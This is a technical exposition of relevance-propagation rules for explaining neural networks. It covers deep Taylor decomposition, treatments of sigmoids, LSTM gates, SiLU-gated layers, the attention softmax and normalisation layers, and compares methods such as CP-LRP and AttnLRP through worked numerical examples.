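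Kohlbrenner and colleagues proposed a well-known combination of rules in 2020. According to *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), it uses the z rule in the fully connected layers near the output and the αβ rule in the convolutional layers, where each neuron takes input from only a small patch of the layer below. An optional flat rule, which spreads relevance evenly regardless of the weights, can replace the αβ rule in the lowest layers. The signed relevances in the upper layers let the heatmap change with the class, and the αβ rule reduces noise.

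Another common arrangement uses the γ rule in the middle of the network and the ε rule near the output. The ε rule is the z rule with a small constant added to the magnitude of the denominator, so it absorbs some relevance, mostly from weakly activated neurons. With ε = 0.5 and no bias, a neuron whose weighted inputs add up to 3 passes on 86% of its relevance, but one whose inputs add up to 0.1 passes on only 17%. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) uses this arrangement, with the z^B rule near the input, to find classifiers that make correct predictions for the wrong reasons.

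These combinations are less well supported by the original theory. The training-free model relied on the z⁺ rule above each layer, which keeps the top-down factor positive and its denominator a sum of positive terms. Under the z or ε rule, positive and negative terms can nearly cancel, leaving the denominator close to zero, so a small change in one activation can change the factor a lot. Each layer's rule still has a root point, but the argument for treating the factor as constant no longer applies.

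The case for mixing rules is therefore mainly empirical. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes the resulting maps as more faithful to the model's behaviour than those from any single rule. It also warns that some rules can assign relevance to an input that has no effect on the output.

*Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) compares rules on synthetic graphs where the nodes that determine the answer are known. When these nodes formed a regular structure, such as a hub or a pathway, the ε and γ rules always ranked a correct node first. They also placed about 93% to 98% of the relevance on the correct nodes and did consistently better than the αβ and z⁺ rules. When the signal was confined to a few scattered nodes, every rule did badly. The top-ranked node was correct in only 27% to 33% of cases, although the classifier was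 also less accurate here, at about 80%.

This is better evidence than judging heatmaps by eye, and it counts against z⁺, the rule DTD originally prescribed for every layer above the first. But it comes from graph networks, and the best rule for an image classifier could differ.

For a ReLU image classifier, a reasonable default today is the z or ε rule in the upper layers, γ in the middle and z^B on the pixels. If the inputs have no natural bounds, the w² rule can replace z^B. *Hidden Monotonicity* describes current practice for the other parts of the network, which is to merge normalisation layers into the neighbouring linear or convolutional layers, send all the relevance at a max-pooling layer to the largest activation, and split relevance equally between two branches added by a shortcut connection. The equal split departs from DTD, which divides the relevance of a sum in proportion to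 its terms. If the branches contribute 9 and 1, DTD gives them 90% and 10%.

The default still requires the user to set γ and ε, whereas the original method needed no tuning. Sixt and Landgraf quote later advice from Montavon and colleagues to inspect the layers' properties and ask the user which kind of explanation is easiest to understand. This advice is sensible for presenting a heatmap, but an easily understood explanation can still misrepresent the network.

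*Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* (2025) lists the handling of the bias as one of DTD's two core design choices, alongside the root point. For the example neuron, the z rule distributes the bias among the inputs, while expanding at the origin leaves it unassigned. Software packages may handle the bias differently, so anyone comparing two heatmaps should check both the rule and the bias handling used for each.

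## Passing relevance through sigmoids and other one-input activations

Deep Taylor decomposition relies on active ReLU neurons being linear, but many networks use smooth activations such as the sigmoid, the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), GELU and SiLU. Each of these has a single input z, so relevance does not need to be divided among inputs, but part of the output may not be attributable to z.

### Activations that are zero at zero

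SiLU is z·σ(z), where σ is the sigmoid. GELU is z times the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. SiLU, GELU and tanh are all zero at z = 0, where the sigmoid equals ½. Softplus, ln(1 + e^z), is a smooth version of the ReLU and equals ln 2 ≈ 0.693 at z = 0. The sigmoid and softplus are positive everywhere, so neither has a root.

A root at zero has limited use. The table shows the expansion of each activation around 0, used to explain its output at z = 3.

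| Activation | Output at 3 | Zero-order term | First-order term | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | 0.995 | 0 | 3 | −2.005 |
| GELU | 2.996 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.496 |
| SiLU | 2.858 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.358 |
| Sigmoid | 0.953 | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.297 |
| Softplus | 3.049 | 0.693 | 1.5 | 0.855 |

Tanh, GELU and SiLU have no zero-order term, but the first-order term is three times the output for tanh and only about half the output for GELU and SiLU.

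### Why a reference at minus infinity doesn't help

Expanding an output probability around −10 left almost all of it in the remainder, and a sigmoid inside the network behaves the same way. At z̃ = −m, for large m, the slope is about e^(−m) and the distance to the input is z + m, which makes the first-order term about (z + m)e^(−m). Moving the reference one unit further left adds 1 to the distance but multiplies the slope by only 0.37, so the product shrinks towards zero. At z = 3, where the output is 0.953, the terms are:

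| Reference point | Zero-order term | First-order term | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.525 | 0.308 |
| −5 | 0.007 | 0.053 | 0.893 |
| −10 | 0.00005 | 0.0006 | 0.952 |

Higher-order terms can't recover the loss either. The sigmoid's Taylor series converges only within the distance from its reference point z̃ to the nearest zero of the sigmoid's denominator. The nearest zeros are the imaginary numbers ±πi, so this distance is √(z̃² + π²). For a reference point of −10 it is 10.5, but the input is 13 away, so the series diverges. Softplus has the same problem because its derivative is the sigmoid.

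### Four treatments of a single sigmoid

Gradient × input assigns z a relevance of only 0.136 at z = 3, where the output is 0.953. At z = −3 the slope is the same but z is negative, so the relevance is −0.136, while the output is 0.047. As z increases, the relevance peaks at 0.224 near z = 1.54 and then falls towards zero.

The identity rule passes all the relevance to z. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) justify this rule in *AttnLRP*, which extends LRP to the transformer networks behind current language models. An activation has one input and one output, so if relevance must be conserved, all of it must pass to that input.

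Recentring uses the identity

σ(z) − ½ = ½ tanh(z/2)

It leaves the ½ unassigned, as a bias, and passes the rest to z.

DeepLIFT's Rescale rule replaces the slope with the finite-difference ratio (σ(z) − σ(z₀))/(z − z₀), where z₀ is the neuron's reference value. Multiplying this ratio by z − z₀ gives z a relevance of σ(z) − σ(z₀), so σ(z₀) stays unassigned.

| Method | Relevance at z = 3 | Unassigned | Relevance at z = −3 | Unassigned |
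|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.136 | 0.817 | −0.136 | 0.183 |
| Identity rule | 0.953 | 0 | 0.047 | 0 |
| Recentring | 0.453 | 0.5 | −0.453 | 0.5 |
| Rescale from z₀ = −1 | 0.684 | 0.269 | −0.222 | 0.269 |

Recentring gives the same result as Rescale from z₀ = 0. For tanh, GELU and SiLU, Rescale from zero is the same as the identity rule, because these activations are zero at zero and so leave nothing unassigned. For the sigmoid, the identity rule in effect compares the output with 0, which the sigmoid approaches only as z goes to minus infinity. The rule therefore gives z = −3 a small positive relevance, even though this input makes the output much lower than the ½ it would be at z = 0.

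The choice matters because we can write the same network in two ways and get different relevances. For example, 2σ(x) − 1 equals tanh(x/2), and both are 0.905 at x = 3. With tanh, the identity rule assigns all 0.905 to x. With the sigmoid, it assigns 1.905 to x and −1 to the output neuron's bias. At x = −3, the output is −0.905, and the rule assigns −0.905 to x with tanh but +0.095 with the sigmoid. Recentring removes the discrepancy because it turns the sigmoid version into the tanh version.

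### When the identity rule becomes unstable

Conserving the sigmoid's full output can also produce very large relevances one layer further down. Suppose a sigmoid neuron has weights (1, −1) and inputs (2, 1.99), so its weighted sum is 0.01 and its output is 0.5025. The identity rule assigns 0.5025 to the sum, and the z rule divides this in proportion to the terms 2 and −1.99, which gives the inputs relevances of about 100.5 and −100. These add up to the right total, but they would dominate any heatmap. With a tanh activation, the output is 0.01 and the inputs receive 2 and −1.99. Recentring the sigmoid gives them 0.5 and −0.4975.

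According to Achtibat and colleagues, this instability arises when an input of zero receives relevance because the function is not zero there. They use this argument to justify keeping a bias term in the softmax. The argument applies equally to a sigmoid, although they state the identity rule for every activation with one input and one output. The feed-forward layers in their experiments use GELU or SiLU, so they didn't encounter the problem there.

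In their study of subject–verb agreement, Arras and colleagues show how to apply the identity rule with ordinary gradient software. They rewrite the activation g(z) as z·[g(z)/z] and treat the ratio as a constant when computing gradients. This leaves the network's output unchanged and makes gradient × input produce the identity rule. When z is zero, they set the output to a constant zero, which is correct for GELU and SiLU. With similar changes to the other nonlinear layers, their implementation of the AttnLRP rules ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original software on two language models.

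For a sigmoid between two ordinary layers, recentring or Rescale seems safer than the identity rule, because the unassigned amount is a known constant and relevance becomes zero when z reaches its reference value.

### How DeepLIFT chooses the reference value

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a method that needs only one reference input, so the user doesn't have to choose reference values for thousands of neurons separately. The method runs this input through the network and uses each neuron's resulting value as its reference value. It then calculates a multiplier for each connection by dividing the contribution by the difference from the reference, and combines the multipliers backward with the chain rule, as if they were derivatives.

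Suppose a sigmoid neuron has z = 2x₁ + x₂, an input of (1, 1) and a reference of (0, 0). From the reference to the input, z rises from 0 to 3 and the output from 0.5 to 0.953, so the sigmoid's multiplier is 0.453/3 = 0.151. Multiplying by the weights gives x₁ a contribution of 0.302 and x₂ a contribution of 0.151. The multiplier is the sigmoid's average slope between the reference and the input, and integrated gradients would give the same value for this neuron.

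Finite differences solve two problems with gradients. The first is that the gradient of a sigmoid is close to zero when the sigmoid saturates. At z = 10, gradient × input assigns the sigmoid's input a relevance of only 0.0005, while Rescale with a reference of zero assigns it 0.49995. The second is that gradients can jump. For a ReLU with input x and a bias of −10, gradient × input assigns no relevance to x at x = 9.99, but at x = 10.01 it assigns 10.01 to x and −10 to the bias. At that point, Rescale assigns the whole output, 0.01, to x.

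Shrikumar and colleagues also describe a case where Rescale gives a misleading result. A ReLU network can compute the smaller of two inputs as i₁ − max(0, i₁ − i₂). At (3, 2), with a reference of (0, 0), the ReLU's multiplier is 1, so it passes back 3 for i₁ and −2 for i₂. Subtracting these from the direct contributions, 3 for i₁ and 0 for i₂, leaves i₁ with 0 and i₂ with 2. The smaller input receives all the relevance, even though setting either input to zero would make the output zero.

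Their RevealCancel rule handles positive and negative contributions to an activation separately, averaging the effect of adding each one first and adding it second. In this example it assigns 2 and −1 at the ReLU, and the final contributions are 1 and 1. Rescale fails here because it sums several inputs before assigning each its contribution, not because of the activation's shape.

### Sigmoids that act as gates

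Sigmoids inside a network often multiply another neuron instead of feeding a weighted sum. The standard example is the LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a memory c. At step t it computes

c_t = i_t·s_t + f_t·c_(t−1)

where s_t is new information, usually the output of a tanh. The input gate i_t and the forget gate f_t are sigmoids that control how much new information enters and how much old memory remains. A third gate controls how much of the memory the cell outputs.

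LRP can handle the sum in this formula like any other, but each product needs a rule for dividing relevance between the gate and the signal. In *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019) give all the relevance to the signal. They argue that a gate controls the flow of information and is not information itself.

They also derive this signal-take-all rule from a Taylor expansion. Let z_g be the weighted sum going into the gate and z_s the one going into the signal. They model the relevance of the product as

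R = σ(z_g)·tanh(z_s)·c

with c treated as a constant. The sigmoid is never zero, so the product can be zero only where z_s = 0, and the nearest root is (z_g, 0). The gate's first-order term contains the factor tanh(0), so it is zero at this root and at every other. The property that makes a lone sigmoid hard to explain therefore settles how to treat it as a gate.

The expansion determines which input receives relevance but not how much. With z_g = 0 and z_s = 1.1, the product is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, but the signal's first-order term is 0.5 × 1.1 = 0.55. Signal-take-all assigns 0.4 so that relevance is conserved. The derivation also depends on the signal having a root. If the signal were a sigmoid too, the product would never be zero.

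*Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) reaches the same rule by treating gates as weights that change at each time step. It also cites earlier work suggesting that LRP does poorly on LSTMs when gates receive relevance. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019) combines the gate rule with the identity rule for the tanh.

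The main alternative is to split the relevance equally, but in an LSTM's memory, repeated splitting takes most of the relevance away from the step that supplied the information. Suppose the forget gate stays at almost 1 for ten steps while nothing new enters, so the stored value barely changes. An equal split sends half the relevance to the forget gate at each step, and only 1/1,024 of it reaches the original step. The rest goes to the gates, and through them to the words the network read in the meantime. Arras and colleagues point out that a forget gate near 1 lets an LSTM learn equally from early and late words, so this situation should be common.

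Arras and colleagues compared signal-take-all with an equal split and two kinds of proportional split on sentiment analysis and a toy numeric task, and report that the tests support their scheme. The numeric task is the more demanding test, because if a network adds numbers, we know how much relevance each number should receive. They also changed the LSTM's activations, gates and connections to make its predictions easier to explain, and applied the modified network to a reinforcement-learning problem.

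Signal-take-all can still hide a word that acts through a gate. Suppose an LSTM reads "not good", and "not" lowers the gate on "good" to 0.1. The signal is 0.8, so the product is 0.08. The rule gives all 0.08 to the signal and nothing to "not", although "not" is why so little of the signal got through.

Recentring suggests a compromise in which the gate is compared with ½ and the signal with 0. Averaging over the two orders in which the gate and signal can change, as the Shapley value does, gives the signal 0.24 and the gate −0.16, which add up to 0.08. "Not" now receives negative relevance through the gate. A gate at exactly ½ receives nothing, as under signal-take-all. The compromise avoids the instability near z_g = 0, but over many time steps it would still move relevance from the memory to the forget gates.

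### Gated layers in language models

Many current language models have gated feed-forward layers, which compute

SiLU(W₁x) ⊙ W₂x

where W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices and ⊙ multiplies the two resulting lists number by number. The SiLU half acts as the gate, but it differs from an LSTM gate in two ways. It can be zero, and it has no upper limit. At z = 3 it is already 2.86, and for larger z it is almost equal to z, so the layer nearly multiplies two ordinary numbers. The product has roots at zero gate and at zero signal, and the Taylor argument for giving everything to the signal no longer works.

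Achtibat and colleagues split the relevance of a product ab equally between its two factors. They expand the product at the input itself. The derivative with respect to a is b, so a's first-order term is ab, and b's term is also ab. These add up to 2ab, twice the output, so the bias is −ab. Dividing the bias equally between the factors leaves each with ab/2, which is also the Shapley value with a baseline of zero. The Taylor expansion doesn't require this equal division, though.

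They tested the change separately from their other rules. Both versions in the comparison below use the AttnLRP rules for attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different tokens. One version treats the SiLU half as a constant weight, which amounts to signal-take-all, and the other splits relevance equally.

| Model and task | Signal takes all | Equal split |
|---|---|---|
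| LLaMA 2, film reviews | 2.09 | 2.50 |
| LLaMA 2, Wikipedia text | 9.49 | 10.93 |
| Mixtral 8x7b, question answering | 0.70 | 0.78 |

For LLaMA 2, Achtibat and colleagues replaced the tokens' internal representations with zeros, once starting with the most relevant token and once with the least relevant. The score is the area between the two curves of the model's output, so a higher score means a better ranking. For Mixtral, the score is the fraction of questions for which the most relevant token was inside the marked answer.

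The equal split raises the LLaMA 2 scores by 20% and 15%, well beyond the reported standard errors of about 0.05 and 0.13. This is good evidence for using it in SiLU-gated layers, but little evidence for using it in LSTMs, whose sigmoid gates work differently and whose memory repeats the split at every step. The scores also measure only how well the relevances rank or locate tokens, not whether half is the right share.

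### Higher-order derivatives in smooth networks

A ReLU network's linear regions restrict how far a reference point can be from the input. Sixt and Landgraf consider whether softplus would remove this restriction, since it is smooth and has no such regions. They conclude that the repeated expansions would then bring in derivatives of higher and higher order.

A single chain of neurons is enough to see why. Suppose a neuron's relevance is s(a), where s is softplus and a is the activation below. Expanding around a reference point ã passes down

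r(a) = s′(ã)·(a − ã)

To continue to the next layer, DTD has to expand r, so it needs the derivative of r. If ã changes with a at the rate ã′, this derivative is

r′(a) = s″(ã)·ã′·(a − ã) + s′(ã)·(1 − ã′)

The first term contains a second derivative. Differentiating again for the layer below produces a third derivative, and a network with n layers produces derivatives of order n. In a ReLU network, s″ is zero everywhere except at the kink, so the term vanishes. It also vanishes if the reference point is the same for every input, but the roots used in DTD's rules generally depend on the input.

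Sixt and Landgraf note that nobody knows how these chains of derivatives behave. Xiao and colleagues measured their network's higher derivatives and found that they became enormous when the weights were large, which gives some reason to worry.

The identity rule avoids this calculation by passing relevance through the activation unchanged. The gradient implementation treats the ratio g(z)/z as a constant, so it never uses the derivative of g. However, the ratio varies with z. For the sigmoid, it falls from 0.318 at z = 3 to 0.166 at z = 6. For softplus, it is close to 1 for large z but 1.95 at z = 0.5. Treating the ratio as constant ignores how the relevance changes between the reference point and the input, which a Taylor expansion has to account for.

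Sixt and Landgraf's objection therefore still applies. The identity rule follows from conservation and from the activation having only one input, so it is the same for any such activation, however strongly curved. It doesn't specify a reference point, so we can't check whether an expansion around one would be accurate. Experiments can still show that the rule produces useful heatmaps, but its connection to Taylor's theorem is weak. The softmax lacks even this justification, because each of its outputs depends on all of its inputs.

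## Passing relevance through the softmax and normalisation layers of a transformer

Transformers use a softmax in each attention layer to calculate how much one token draws on the others. A relevance rule for the softmax has to divide the relevance among several inputs, unlike the identity rule for sigmoids.

To update a token, an attention layer calculates a query from that token, and a key and a value from every token it can see. The scaled dot product of the query with a key gives a score for how well the two match. The softmax turns the N scores into N weights, and the output is the weighted sum of the values:

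s_i = e^(x_i) / Σ_k e^(x_k) and y = Σ_i s_i v_i

Here x_i is the score of token i and v_i is its value. Scores of (2, 1, 0) give weights of (0.665, 0.245, 0.090), so values of 3, 1 and 0 give an output of 2.240. In practice, each value is a long list of numbers, and the formula applies to each number in the list separately. A layer usually runs several of these units, called attention heads, in parallel.

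### Why attention weights have no root

An attention weight is a softmax output, so it is never zero and has no root to use as a reference point. With a classifier, we could avoid this problem by explaining the logit instead of the probability. But an attention layer multiplies the values by the weights, not by the scores, so relevance has to pass through the softmax to reach the scores.

The weights also add up to one, so lowering one weight raises the others. When all the scores are zero, each of the N weights is 1/N. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the zero-order term of each weight is then only 0.001, but these terms still add up to 1.

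Every treatment below that lets relevance into the softmax uses its derivatives or avoids them deliberately. Write Z for the sum of the exponentials, so that s_j = e^(x_j)/Z, and let δ_ij be 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. The derivative of Z with respect to x_i is e^(x_i), and the quotient rule gives

∂s_j/∂x_i = (δ_ij · e^(x_j) · Z − e^(x_j) · e^(x_i)) / Z² = s_j(δ_ij − s_i)

Raising the i-th score increases its own softmax weight s_i at the rate s_i(1 − s_i) and reduces every other weight s_j at the rate s_i s_j. Because the weights sum to 1, the derivatives of s_j with respect to all the scores add up to s_j(1 − 1) = 0. Adding the same number to every score therefore leaves the weights unchanged.

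### Sharing the zero-order term equally

The oldest of these treatments comes from image classifiers. Binder, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers*, wanted a rule for neurons that don't consist of a weighted sum followed by an activation function. They expand the neuron around a reference point and add an equal share of the zero-order term to each of the n first-order terms:

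z_i = f(x̃)/n + ∂f/∂x_i|x̃ · (x_i − x̃_i)

An ordinary LRP rule then divides the relevance in proportion to these z's, which conserves the total whatever the size of the remainder.

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, adapted this to attention. They wanted to know what proportion of each predicted word came from the source sentence and what proportion from the translation so far, which requires relevances with a fixed total. Their reference point is the origin, where all the scores are zero, but they take the gradient at the actual input x. To get there, they approximate the function at the origin by expanding around x, and then rearrange:

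f(0) ≈ f(x) − Σ_i ∂f/∂x_i|x · x_i, so f(x) ≈ f(0) + Σ_i ∂f/∂x_i|x · x_i

For the first weight in the example, the zero-order term is 1/3, which is split equally among the three scores, giving each 0.111. The first-order terms are 0.445, −0.163 and 0. Adding these gives z's of 0.557, −0.052 and 0.111. Voita and colleagues divide relevance with the αβ rule and keep only positive contributions. If the first weight has a relevance of 1, the three scores receive 0.834, 0 and 0.166.

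The second token lowered the first attention weight, but the rule's relevance scores don't show this. The third token receives 0.166 even though its first-order term is zero, so all of its relevance is a share of a constant that can't be attributed to any input.

The z's add up to 0.616, while the actual weight is 0.665. A standard expansion, with the gradient also taken at the origin, gives 0.667, but it is this close only by luck. At scores of (10, 5, 0), the first weight is 0.993, while the standard expansion gives 2 and the version with the gradient at x gives 0.367. The rule rescales the shares to the correct total, so neither error would be visible in the relevances.

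Achtibat and colleagues object that the equal shares can give relevance to a score near zero, which causes the same instability as the identity rule does on a sigmoid. If the third score were 0.01, the sum of 1 and −0.99, its relevance of about 0.166 would turn into 16.6 and −16.5 one step further down. They make the same objection to passing each weight's relevance to its own score, as the identity rule does on the softmax. In one LLaMA 2 example, both options produced relevances of around 10¹⁵.

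That example used the AttnLRP rules, including the ε rule, in all the other layers. With the positive-only rule of Voita and colleagues, the denominator in the case above would be 1 instead of 0.01, and the relevance wouldn't explode. The example therefore doesn't quite test their method, although Achtibat and colleagues report that the original version was also unstable in preliminary experiments.

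A second problem arises where the attention weights multiply the values. A linear rule can treat the values as fixed and give all the relevance to the weights, or treat the weights as fixed and give it all to the values. Achtibat and colleagues prove that doing both, as they say Voita and colleagues do, doubles the total relevance. Arras and colleagues note that such methods restore conservation only by normalising the relevances afterwards. Normalising guarantees the correct total, so the total can't be used to check whether the layer divided its relevance sensibly.

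### Holding the attention weights constant

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, start from gradient × input and ask where it breaks conservation in a transformer. One place is the attention head. Suppose that f is the output y itself and that the layer has no biases. In the notation used here, their formula for the total relevance of the tokens is

Σ R = y + 2 · Cov(x, v)

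where Cov(x, v) is the covariance of the scores and values, with each token weighted by its attention weight. In the example, the average of score times value is 4.236, and the product of the two averages is 1.575 × 2.240 = 3.529. The covariance is 0.707, so gradient × input distributes 3.654 units of relevance for an output of 2.240.

The factor of 2 appears because a score is a product of a query and a key, and gradient × input counts the effect of the score once for each. (Ali and colleagues assume that scores and token representations average to zero, but the covariance terms are the same without that assumption.) A head that gives high scores to tokens with high values has a positive covariance and so gets too much relevance, while a head with a negative covariance gets too little.

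Their remedy is to hold the weights constant, which turns the head into a linear layer whose weights happen to be s_i. The z rule then divides the output's relevance among the values:

R(v_i) = (s_i v_i / Σ_k s_k v_k) · R(y)

The values in the example receive 1.996, 0.245 and 0, which add up to the full 2.240. No relevance enters the softmax, so it doesn't matter that the softmax has no root. Later papers call this method CP-LRP, for conservative propagation.

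Ali and colleagues point to the LSTM rule that gives all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate. The Taylor argument for that rule also applies to attention, because an attention weight, like a sigmoid gate, is never zero.

This conserves relevance but leaves out why the head attended to one token and not another. Suppose a model reads a description of a car and then the question "What colour was it?". If the word "colour" affects the answer only through a query that finds "red" in the description, the head passes all its relevance to "red" and none to "colour". "Colour" can still receive relevance if its value reaches the answer by another route, as it often will in a deep network, but the heatmap can't show how important the word was for finding "red".

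We also can't explain individual queries or keys this way, since their relevance is always zero. Arras and colleagues say that ALTI-Logit, another decomposition method, makes the same simplification.

### Linearising at the actual input

AttnLRP does send relevance into the softmax. Achtibat and colleagues write each weight as a linear function of the scores, using the derivatives at the actual input x, plus whatever is left over:

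s_j(x) = Σ_i ∂s_j/∂x_i · x_i + b̃_j

The leftover b̃_j is a bias term that receives relevance and keeps it. To find how much relevance passes from weight j to score i, we divide the corresponding term by s_j and multiply by the weight's relevance, R_j^out. The s_j cancels with the one in the derivative:

R_(i←j) = x_i(δ_ij − s_i) · R_j^out

Adding up the contributions from all the weights gives the rule:

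R_i = x_i(R_i^out − s_i Σ_j R_j^out)

If all the relevance is on the first weight and equals 1, the three scores receive

R₁ = 2 × (1 − 0.665) = 0.670

R₂ = 1 × (0 − 0.245) = −0.245

R₃ = 0 × (0 − 0.090) = 0

These add up to 0.425, and the remaining 0.575 goes to the bias. The competing token now has negative relevance. A score of zero can't receive any relevance, which avoids the instability.

Achtibat and colleagues also describe a variant for vision transformers, where gradients are noisier, that keeps only the positive terms. The table compares it with the other rules, again for a relevance of 1 on the first weight.

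| Treatment | First score | Second score | Third score | Left on the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, positive terms only (Voita and colleagues) | 0.834 | 0 | 0.166 | 0 |
| Identity rule | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AttnLRP | 0.670 | −0.245 | 0 | 0.575 |
| AttnLRP, positive terms only | 0.538 | 0 | 0 | 0.462 |

CP-LRP has no row because it never gives the weight any relevance to pass on.

It is reasonable for AttnLRP to leave some relevance on a bias, because the softmax outputs 1/N when its inputs are zero, just as a linear layer with a bias has an output when its inputs are zero. The rest is error from approximating a curve with a straight line. In the example, b̃ is 0.383 for the first weight. The softmax's output at zero is 1/3, and the other 0.049 is approximation error. At scores of (10, 5, 0), b̃ is 0.960, and about two thirds of that is approximation error. Calling all of b̃ a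 bias makes this error sound like a property of the softmax.

We can also work out how much relevance gets through in general. Let x̄ = Σ_i s_i x_i be the average score, weighted by attention. Summing the rule over all the scores gives

Σ_i R_i = Σ_j R_j^out · (x_j − x̄)

So the fraction of a weight's relevance that reaches the scores equals its own score minus the average. In the example this is 2 − 1.575 = 0.425, and the bias absorbs the rest. The fraction can also exceed 1, which amplifies the relevance. With one score of 3 and 99 scores of zero, the average is 0.506, so a relevance of 1 on the largest weight becomes 2.49 on its score and the bias receives −1.49. If a weight's score is below average, the fraction is negative, and the relevance reaches the scores with its sign reversed.

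When one token takes nearly all the attention, the softmax is almost flat and very little relevance gets through. With scores of (10, 5, 0), the fraction that gets through is 0.034. Achtibat and colleagues note that this matters less inside attention than at a classifier's output, because their rule for products gives half of the relevance to the values before any reaches the softmax. For a softmax at the output, they suggest dividing the scores by a higher temperature, though they have not studied how well this works. A temperature of 5 turns (10, 5, 0) into (2, 1, 0) and raises the fraction to 0.425, but the explanation then describes a less confident softmax than the one the network used.

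For the whole attention head with values (3, 1, 0), AttnLRP first assigns a relevance of 1.120 to the values and 1.120 to the weights. Of the weights' share, 0.354 reaches the scores and 0.767 stays on the bias. The layer below therefore receives only about two thirds of the output's relevance, whereas CP-LRP passes on all of it.

This loss is sometimes hard to justify. Suppose all three tokens have the value 3. The output is then 3 whatever the scores are, and AttnLRP correctly gives the scores no relevance. But the weights still receive half of the output, 1.5, all of which stays on the bias. The values get only the other 1.5, although they fully determine the output. CP-LRP gives the values the full 3. In a network with many attention heads and direct connections around them, halving the relevance of such a head also makes it look less important than the connections that bypass it.

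So CP-LRP is right when the attention pattern makes no difference to the output. AttnLRP does better when the pattern matters, because it can credit the tokens that determine the pattern. For vision transformers, Achtibat and colleagues themselves recommend bypassing the softmax if efficiency is a priority, since this also removes a source of noise.

### The origin as a hidden reference

AttnLRP linearises at the actual input, so it may seem to need no other reference point. A small calculation with its rule, which Achtibat and colleagues do not include in their paper, suggests otherwise. Add 1 to every score in the example, so that (2, 1, 0) becomes (3, 2, 1). The softmax weights are unchanged. With a relevance of 1 on the first weight, the scores now receive

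R₁ = 3 × 0.335 = 1.004

R₂ = 2 × (−0.245) = −0.489

R₃ = 1 × (−0.090) = −0.090

The sum is still 0.425, because it depends only on distances from the average score. But the first token's relevance has grown by half, the second's has doubled, and the third token, which had no relevance before, now lowers the weight.

The reason is that the rule multiplies each derivative by x_i, which is the distance of the score from zero. The origin is therefore still the point of comparison, even though the derivatives come from somewhere else. Nothing about the softmax makes the origin special. Any list of equal scores produces equal weights, so (1, 1, 1) would be just as neutral. Replacing x_i with x_i − c in the rule shows what happens for other choices of c, using the original scores of (2, 1, 0):

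| Reference scores | First score | Second score | Third score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1, −1) | 1.004 | −0.489 | −0.090 | 0.425 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.670 | −0.245 | 0 | 0.425 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 0.335 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.425 |
| (1.575, 1.575, 1.575) | 0.142 | 0.141 | 0.142 | 0.425 |

The first row matches the shifted example, since raising the scores by 1 has the same effect as lowering the reference by 1. The last row uses the average score x̄ as the reference. Shifting the scores doesn't change the relevances in this row, because the average moves with the scores. All three tokens get nearly the same relevance here. The first token's score is above average and the other two are below it, and both differences raise the first weight. The sign of the second token's relevance depends entirely on the reference.

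In an attention layer, the key bias can cause such a shift, because adding the same vector to every key adds the same number to all the scores for a given query. This changes AttnLRP's relevances for the scores, but not for the tokens. When relevance is propagated from the scores back to the keys and queries, the extra relevance on the key side goes to the key bias. On the query side it cancels, because the factors R_i^out − s_i Σ_j R_j^out add up to zero.

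The dependence on a shift is therefore mainly a problem when interpreting relevances inside the attention layer, and Achtibat and colleagues list the ability to interpret these as an advantage over CP-LRP. The token relevances also have a hidden reference. They are computed by multiplying each number in a token's representation by a derivative, which amounts to comparing the token with an all-zero representation that doesn't correspond to any word.

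### Normalisation layers

Transformers also normalise their activations to keep them at a stable scale. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the activations and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. In both, a small constant ε under the square root prevents division by zero. Learned scaling factors and biases usually follow, and LRP treats these as an ordinary linear layer.

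Unlike the softmax, the normalisation layers have roots. RMSNorm is zero when all its inputs are zero, and LayerNorm is zero when all its inputs are equal. Passing relevance through these layers is difficult because each input affects every output through the shared denominator.

Binder and colleagues faced a similar denominator in the local renormalisation layers of older image classifiers:

y_k = x_k / (1 + b Σ_i x_i²)^c

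They considered two points for the expansion. One was the actual input, and the other was the same input with every neuron except k switched off. At the second point, the derivatives with respect to the neighbouring neurons are zero, so a standard expansion there would give the neighbours nothing. They therefore took the function's value at the second point and the derivatives at the first, the same combination that Voita and colleagues later used:

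y_k ≈ x_k/(1 + b x_k²)^c − 2bc Σ_{j≠k} x_k x_j² / (1 + b Σ_i x_i²)^(c+1)

With b = c = 1 and inputs (2, 1), the first output is 2/6 = 0.333. The formula assigns 0.4 to the first input and −0.111 to its neighbour, leaving a remainder of 0.044. The negative value correctly reflects that the neighbour suppressed the output. Treating the denominator as constant would hide this suppression and assign all the relevance to the first input. The expansion also improved heatmaps in the reported tests when combined with the ε rule and a small ε.

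For a transformer's normalisation layers, taking derivatives at the actual input works much less well. Ali and colleagues prove that gradient × input passes on only a small part of the relevance through LayerNorm:

Σ_i R(x_i) = (1 − Var[x]/(ε + Var[x])) · Σ_i R(y_i)

With a variance of 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, gradient × input passes about one millionth of the relevance through the normalisation layer. The layer removes scale, so doubling all the inputs barely changes the output. The derivative in the direction of the input is therefore almost zero, and the gradient × input scores sum to that derivative.

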